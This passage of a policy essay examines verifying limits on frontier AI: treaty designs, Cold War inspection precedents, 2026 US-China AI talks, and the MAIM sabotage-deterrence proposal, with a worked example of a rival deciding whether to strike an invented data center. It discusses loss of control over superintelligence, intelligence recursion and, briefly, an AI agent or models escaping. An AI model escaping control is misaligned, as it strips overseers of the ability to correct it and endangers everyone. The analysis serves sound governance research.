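This would put real pressure on a country like the United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips, but much less on China, which already can't buy the best American ones. The most advanced chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he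 thinks is many years behind.

Belfield replies that his treaty would at least give China a way to get the restrictions loosened. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger over the export controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could stop allied countries from undercutting each other's rules, but it couldn't inspect Horinger.

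### A treaty that moves chips into monitored buildings

The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would include China from the start. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and each of the two countries would also verify compliance independently.

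The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban is strict enough that Marin, a public project training a model on 792 chips, would exceed the limit nearly threefold.

Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster just below the cutoff could break the ban only slowly. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. To find undeclared chips, governments would use supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places that one side suspects.

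Countries that stayed out of the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state was caught working toward superintelligence, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. At that point the treaty would rely on the kind of sabotage that some strategists propose as an alternative to an agreement.

| | Belfield's agency | The draft treaty |
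|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The agency's auditors | Treaty inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| What states or companies declare | Frontier runs, large data centers, chip ownership | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, new chips, runs above 10²² operations |
| What follows a refusal | No imports of advanced chips | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption |
| China's place | Probably outside | Founding member |

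Neither scheme has a good way to punish the United States or China. Both countries can veto penalties at the UN Security Council and are hard to isolate economically. If one of them expelled the inspectors, the other would most likely stop complying too.

The draft treaty's other weakness is that a country could break it quickly. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which arises because the treaty would keep existing chips running so that people could go on using today's AI. Harrow Flats, at full speed, would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the researchers think rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of the chips.

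### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

The Cold War is the usual evidence that hostile states can inspect each other, though the superpowers took a long time to agree to it. In talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered two or three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. They settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests but banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

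Soviet leaders regarded inspection as legalized spying. In the early 1960s they had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, and inspectors would have revealed that weakness and helped American planners choose targets.

The first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, did not use inspectors. Belfield notes that the two sides relied on "national technical means", such as satellites, seismographs and spies, which didn't need the other side's cooperation. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. This was enough because the agreements limited things like missile silos, which satellites could count.

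The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first under which the superpowers routinely inspected each other's missile sites. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race and had accepted inspections of military exercises the year before. Several features of the treaty also made inspection easier to accept.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. After the deadline for destroying them, any such missile was a violation, so inspectors didn't have to judge how many were too many. Each side could make short-notice visits to agreed lists of sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. American inspectors also lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union built a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, and Soviet inspectors in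 turn lived beside a plant in Utah. The Americans could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray missile canisters as they left, but they had no right to move freely through the factory.

Reciprocity also made the United States more cautious. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, but they dropped the demand in 1987, after Moscow had become more willing to accept inspections. One reason was that Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American defense plants and intelligence sites.

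An AI treaty could copy much of this. The draft treaty would ban large runs, as the INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, so inspectors who found any run above the limit would know it was forbidden. Belfield's scheme would permit approved frontier runs, so its inspectors would have to tell an approved run from an unapproved one.

### How data centers differ from missiles

A banned missile had no civilian use, so the two governments could destroy it and check the wreckage. They also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, which made these missiles easier to give up. But a data center may serve hospitals and banks, and its owner will expect to keep it running. Governments would be restricting how people use the machines, and both sides consider the technology central to their future power.

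Nuclear power is a closer match because a reactor also has a legitimate use, but its inspection rules developed slowly. The IAEA's early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield points out that the agency's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. Frontier training changes far too quickly for inspection rules to take that long.

Some countries have also deceived or defied the agency. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, in Iraq, while part of a secret weapons program operated in other buildings at the same complex. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection the agency had requested. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors with access to only two of the three buildings at Harrow Flats could miss secret work in the third, as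 inspectors did at Tuwaitha.

Short-notice visits would be less useful for checking AI training than for checking missiles. Under the INF Treaty, the host had up to nine hours to take inspectors to the site they had named. Missiles and their launchers are hard to move out of a base in that time, but an engineer can stop a training job and start a harmless one in minutes. Continuous monitoring, as at Votkinsk, would suit data centers better than occasional visits. But the Votkinsk inspectors were looking for an object the size of a truck, and a finished model can leave a data center through a cable. Inspectors would need the network taps and power sensors that researchers are still developing.

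Inspection would also expose more secrets. Chinese officials at Colossus 2 might learn about the work of its three users, all private companies with lawyers and lobbyists. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to protect, and some of their secrets may be military.

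China would have its own reasons to refuse. Inspectors at Horinger could count Huawei's chips and perhaps see how well they work, and Washington would then learn how effective its export controls have been. A country that is behind, or that wants to keep its rival unsure, has the same reason for secrecy that the Soviet Union had in the early 1960s.

Data centers are easier to count than missiles because they can't be driven away and hidden. Satellites could do much of the counting, as they did under the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements.

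### US–China talks since September 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by November", while Beijing uses "in November".

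Describing the aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

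Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

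It was unclear in early December whether officials had held the separate exchange due in November. The two governments' stated aims do not include inspecting data centers or verifying what runs in them, though officials may have discussed either in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even the incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The main US federal bills that would require such reports have not passed.

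A direct channel between governments is still worth having. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles and 24 years before the INF Treaty. If an AI agent escaped, a warning that it was an accident could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But each government chooses what to disclose, so the channel can't show whether either side is training a forbidden model.

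### Whether rivals would let each other in

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult for both. The events of November support his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, and Beijing objected. After the meeting, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good", says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

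The opposing view is that fear can overcome rivalry, as it did between governments with thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist, but argues that it would if leaders understood the danger of extinction. The researchers also estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. On that estimate, a president who wanted a long pause would need China's agreement and a way to check that China was keeping it.

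The two views partly concern different fears. If leaders mainly fear that the other country will win, they have a reason to keep training and to hide what they have. If they mainly fear losing control of the technology, they have a reason to accept mutual inspections, because a rival's model is dangerous to both countries. American and Chinese leaders have expressed both fears this year, but their decisions on chips and training mostly reflect the first. A serious accident could change that quickly, but the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that followed have so far produced only an agreement to send warnings.

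Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work before any of them agrees to halt it. This "off switch" would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and restrict that work. They want it to lead to a worldwide halt, but argue that people who doubt the extinction risk should want it too, because it would also help against terrorism and instability. Rivals might find the off switch easier to accept than a halt, since neither would have to stop training yet. But it would still require inspectors or monitoring equipment at sensitive sites, and a government might refuse simply because it expected to win the race.

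Inspection of frontier sites in either country therefore looks unlikely in the next year or two. An agreement like the one in 1972 is more plausible. The two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centers and promise not to hide the cooling equipment and power lines from each other's satellites. Neither would have to admit a foreign inspector. Each would learn little about what the other's machines were doing, but could notice if a large site was missing from the other's list.

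## Data-center visibility and the threat of sabotage

A government that can't inspect a rival's training sites may still know where the largest ones are, and one proposal is to use that knowledge to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI, and that a state expecting this may decide not to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

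The idea of using force against a data center is a little older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, which used force to back up an agreement, MAIM could begin without one.

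### How MAIM would work

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might design weapons no one else could counter, perhaps even a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state built it carelessly, it might lose control of it, which could kill everyone. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so they have reason to act before the project succeeds. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay presenting the proposal, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond in the same way to an American project.

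Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up.

They arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It rises from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, and ends with wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. A state that starts low gives its rival a chance to back down. Several measures would make the arrangement more stable:

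- Governments would explain in advance which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.
- Companies would build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Governments would avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage, because a project that nobody can stop would alarm everyone else.
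- Rivals would get enough transparency, including inspections, to tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

The proposal depends on frontier AI being hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a government moved its best researchers and chips to a desert compound for a crash program, the compound would be "easily observed by satellite".

Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2025 paper leaves unclear whether it is predicting this behavior or recommending it. In defense, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) predict in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whatever anyone advises, and they recommend MAIM's measures to make that impulse less dangerous.

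### What the threat requires

| Premise | Does it need visible sites? |
|---|---|
| A rival's lead in AI could threaten a state's survival | No |
| The state can see the rival's project | Yes |
| The state can judge when the project becomes intolerable | Yes, and it must also know what the site is doing |
| The state can stop the project, or delay it for long enough | Yes, and the site must be exposed to attack |
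| The rival believes the threat | Partly, since the rival must know that its sites are exposed |
| The rival would rather hold back than risk sabotage | No |

Critics also dispute the premise about survival, which has nothing to do with sites. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, that it could probably steal a leading model, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that even a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might be unable to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments can't stake their security on the hope that it won't. Neither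 side has much evidence, because nobody has observed a full recursion, but fear of one is enough for a government to threaten sabotage.

Public evidence gives fairly good support to the premise that the project is visible, at least for American sites, but judging when the project becomes intolerable is much harder.

### The observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism at length in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published both the article and his reply.

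Arnold first objects that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips, compute and data centers are the easiest parts of an AI project to observe, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because the company had needed much less infrastructure than they expected. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race toward superintelligence and launch an attack.

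Rapid progress increases the threat of sabotage, because a laboratory could make a breakthrough before its rivals understood what they were seeing. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack immediately, and it may attack if it thinks the alternative is permanent domination. Its rival may foresee this and attack first.

Arnold also expects AI development to be spread over many laboratories and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and he thinks China can spy on them more easily than American agencies can spy on Chinese laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once AI development requires less centralized computing, but Arnold points out that the tools for it don't exist yet.

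The spying itself could cause a crisis. An agent who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods for building it. Each government would have reason to hide its progress and spread false information that made it look further behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks, and argue that this is why states need agreed escalation ladders, transparency and verification. They also say that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is weak enough for a capable state to learn what they are doing.

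The reply is a reasonable defense of discussing the problem early, but it gives less support to the claim that known sites make deterrence work. A data center's size and heat show a rival that someone is doing a lot of computing, which was never in dispute. The rival would have to get the rest of the information from spies or the transparency measures, and the spies would have to keep succeeding as the laboratories improved their security.

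### A worked decision to strike

Suppose a foreign rival is watching Harrow Flats, the invented campus. It fears losing 100 units of whatever it values if the campus produces a decisive AI, and an attack would cost it 20, counting the risk of retaliation. Assume for now that an attack would certainly work. The rival comes out ahead by striking if:

belief that the project is decisive × 100 > 20

It therefore strikes if its belief exceeds 20/100, or 20 percent.

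The rival starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that Harrow Flats houses a decisive project. It buys a satellite picture, which shows a large campus with its cooling running hard. The campus would look the same if the developer were answering customers' questions, so the rival keeps its estimate at 5 percent and does nothing. If Harrow Flats does house a decisive project, deterrence has failed, because a developer that understands this has no reason to stop.

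A more fearful rival starts with an estimate of 25 percent. The same picture doesn't change that estimate, so the rival attacks. If Harrow Flats is an ordinary data center, the rival has destroyed a harmless campus, possibly including the hospital group's servers in the third building.

The developer's behavior doesn't affect what happens to it in either case. A threat deters a developer only if holding back makes an attack less likely. If the rival has only pictures, the risk of attack depends on how frightened the rival already was.

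Better information would change this. Suppose a source inside the campus would raise the alarm for 90 percent of decisive projects and 10 percent of ordinary ones. An alarm would raise the calm rival's belief that the project is decisive from 5 percent to 32 percent, enough to justify a strike. Without an alarm, the fearful rival's belief would fall from 25 percent to under 4 percent, and that rival would leave the campus alone. The developer would then have a reason to hold back from a decisive project. But by the calm rival's estimate, about two-thirds of the campuses that prompted an alarm would still be ordinary, because ordinary campuses are much more common.

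The result also depends on the costs.

| Change to the example | Belief needed to strike | Rival at 5% | Rival at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Waits | Strikes |
| The attack averts only half the loss | 40% | Waits | Waits |
| Fear of retaliation raises the cost to 60 | 60% | Waits | Waits |
| The feared loss is only 50 | 40% | Waits | Waits |
| A remote site lowers the cost to 10 | 10% | Waits | Strikes |
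| The feared loss is 500 | 4% | Strikes | Strikes |

Moving data centers away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also reduce the downside of attacking, so a state might act on weaker evidence. The last row is more worrying because MAIM's defenders describe the loss as national survival, which makes 500 a fairer value for it than 100. A state that believed this would attack a campus it thought 95 percent likely to be harmless. High stakes make the threat of sabotage easier to believe, but they also make mistaken attacks much more common.

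Real leaders don't make decisions by this kind of arithmetic, and they would probably demand more evidence than it requires before committing an act of war. Deterrence would then fail more often, and innocent data centers would be safer.

### Where to draw a red line

A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, an act that would trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equally clear red line, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

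Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation without human involvement. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that rely on words like "reasonable". Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it by talking to each other or, if that failed, through limited early attacks.

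The power grid is a favorable example, though, because everyone notices when it goes down, even if it is unclear how much damage is too much. A rival may not know that a recursion has happened, because AI systems doing research run copies of a model and train new ones, which a large developer's data centers already do. METR's October 2026 findings at Anthropic suggest how gradual the change can be. The company's use of AI in research had been speeding up its progress for about a year, and a foreign government would have had trouble identifying the month in which it crossed the line.

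MIRI's essay adds that a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react. The systems that do permitted software development could switch to AI research with little warning. A foreign government couldn't rely on earlier signs either, since developers have trouble predicting their next model's abilities and often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. Some people also think a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that transparency measures would let states set earlier red lines if the projections are wrong.

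Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand those transparency measures. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state that can't see whether its rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to punish it for doing so. The state could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival opened its sites, but the rival would treat that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add verification later. This avoids the circularity only if the early espionage is good enough to show whether the rival has crossed the line.

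Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Visible sites suit this version of MAIM best. If two governments agreed that no campus could exceed 500 megawatts, a satellite could detect a violation even if no one knew what the chips were doing, and the problem in the worked example would disappear.

A size limit also forbids harmless data centers, and five American sites already exceed it. Washington would have to dismantle part of its industry or insist on a limit high enough to spare it. A threat to bomb a half-built data center because of what it might hold in three years may also not be very believable.

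### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state can deter a project by threatening to ruin it only if it is able to do so. According to MIRI's essay, sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises that simulate an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both slowed down, but he had not seen sabotage, even physical strikes, halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and players can only do what the game's designers thought of.

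The threat of delay may not be much of a deterrent when the prize is world domination. Rehman and his coauthors at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. If sabotage is most likely against the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. If it protects its project, it must spend money and time that would otherwise go into research. And if it hardens its sites and also refuses to talk, other governments learn something about its intentions.

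This is a more modest claim than the name "mutual assured malfunction" implies. A threat that slows a race and steers it away from its most dangerous methods would be useful, just as a halt that only delays a training run can be. But to get that delay, states would have to accept a higher risk of war for as long as they relied on the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to be temporary, since algorithms and chips would keep improving until nobody needed a giant data center to go beyond today's frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, and want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

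### Believing the threat

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work:

- The red line is clear.
- Each side can see an attack coming.
- It can tell who is attacking.
- Its ability to retaliate would survive the attack.
- Its retaliation would almost certainly succeed.
- Nuclear weapons rarely escape their owners' control.
- Both sides understand all of this.

They judge that MAIM clearly lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the rest.

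Hendrycks and Khoja object that this wrongly holds MAIM to the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive an attack. It doesn't need attribution either, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out.

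They are right about the surviving arsenal. The point about attribution fits badly with their suggestion that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. If a training cluster fails and nobody knows why, the developer may blame its own engineers and carry on. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part, which is that China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

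This is the main reason Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader thinking of sabotaging an American AI project might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy as evidence that vague threats work. If the policy does deter cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter the sabotage that MAIM requires, particularly now that the Justice Department has told a court that one data center's power supply is vital to national security.

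Jacob Stokes, the former national security official who wrote the CNAS report, is less worried about milder forms of sabotage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him saying that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline suggests more support for bombing than the quoted passages do. Stokes calls physical attack the final option and the one with the most risk of escalation.

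Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, leaving only missiles. Frontier projects will probably become more secure, and may use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. A government with only missiles left might mistakenly decide that a particular data center was training its rival's most advanced model, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. It would then have to choose between firing on the data center and abandoning its threat. For the threat to deter, leaders would also have to share the belief that frontier AI is extremely dangerous or decisive. A leader who didn't might ignore a warning that everyone else considered obvious.

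The MAIM proposal is that states should leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, which was easier to recommend in 2025. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has tightened its security for good safety reasons, but a rival might think it is preparing to seek dominance. Weak security also helps thieves and escaping models, so few companies would keep it weak to reassure a foreign government.

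Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, though. An all-out race also makes nuclear war more likely, and they can't say which is worse. A deterrence regime might give researchers more time to make AI safe, or it might encourage governments to build AI systems to fight their rivals. They prefer cooperation, and think deterrence deserves the most consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looks imminent.

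The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critics call a threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country seeking dominance is the aggressor, so the threat is self-defense. They expect most governments to come to agree, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, a government that struck first by bombing a data center would be committing an act of war in response to normal business. It would have to persuade its allies otherwise, probably with evidence it couldn't publish.

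### Attacks on data centers in 2026

States have already attacked data centers, though not to stop a training run. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that on 1 March Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a planned $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat.

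Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* adds that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first, and that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets. It argues that Iran meant to punish American companies and their regional customers, and to show that more attacks would follow if it didn't get what it wanted.

These attacks show that a government at war will hit a commercial data center whose location it knows. They provide little evidence about MAIM, because Iran didn't need to know what the servers were doing; damage to any of them served its purpose. A state trying to stop one dangerous project has to pick the right building, and would want to stop short of war.

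Governments and companies have begun to treat where data centers are built as a security question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will attract more attention from adversaries that want to impose costs on a rival. In a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller propose limiting the effect of attacks through a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Karl Mueller also cowrote RAND's earlier critique of MAIM.

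AGI Rideout conflicts with MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed. In the worked example, a country that expected to survive its rival's success would fear a smaller loss, and resilient data centers would make the rival harder to set back. Both changes mean a country would need to be more confident of the threat to justify a strike. The drawback is that neither country could then stop the other's project if it was about to go badly wrong.

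### A known address as a target and as a place to inspect

The same satellite picture of Harrow Flats is much more useful to an official who wants to inspect the site than to a general who wants to threaten it. Suppose an inspection has a downside of 1 unit and an attack has a downside of 20, and that officials would halt a decisive project if they found one. An inspection is then worthwhile whenever they believe there is more than a 1 percent chance that the site houses such a project. At 5 percent, knowing the address is enough to justify an inspection but falls far short of justifying a missile strike.

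| | Threat of sabotage | Lawful inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What a known address provides | A target | A place to send inspectors |
| Who works out what the site is doing | Spies and analysts outside | Inspectors inside |
| Belief needed to act, in the example | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of a mistake | Wrecked servers, perhaps a war | A wasted visit |
| Developer's best protection | Hiding, hardening or scattering the work | Keeping good records, or going to court |
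| Whose consent it needs | Nobody's | The legislature at home, the other government abroad |

The last row is the reason anyone considers threats, since a foreign government can refuse to admit inspectors.

The two uses of visibility also interfere with each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. The access that lets a state check a rival's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later war. An inspector who finds out which hall at Harrow Flats trains the developer's best model has also identified a target. If the inspector's government has announced that it might attack such halls, the host has a good reason to refuse inspections.

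Daley considers a limited bargain in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. He thinks it is plausible if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no reason to give warning. But MAIM assumes that a lead could be decisive. The fear that would make a government threaten sabotage therefore also makes its rival less willing to share the information that would keep the threat from going wrong.

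The threat of sabotage could also reduce the number of known sites over time. Companies publicize their large campuses because the news appeals to investors and customers. If these campuses became likely targets, a government might pay its country's developers to use many smaller sites, despite the lost efficiency, and might classify their locations, permits and power contracts. Domestic regulators with security clearances could still find the sites, but journalists, independent researchers and most foreign governments would lose much of what they can now see.
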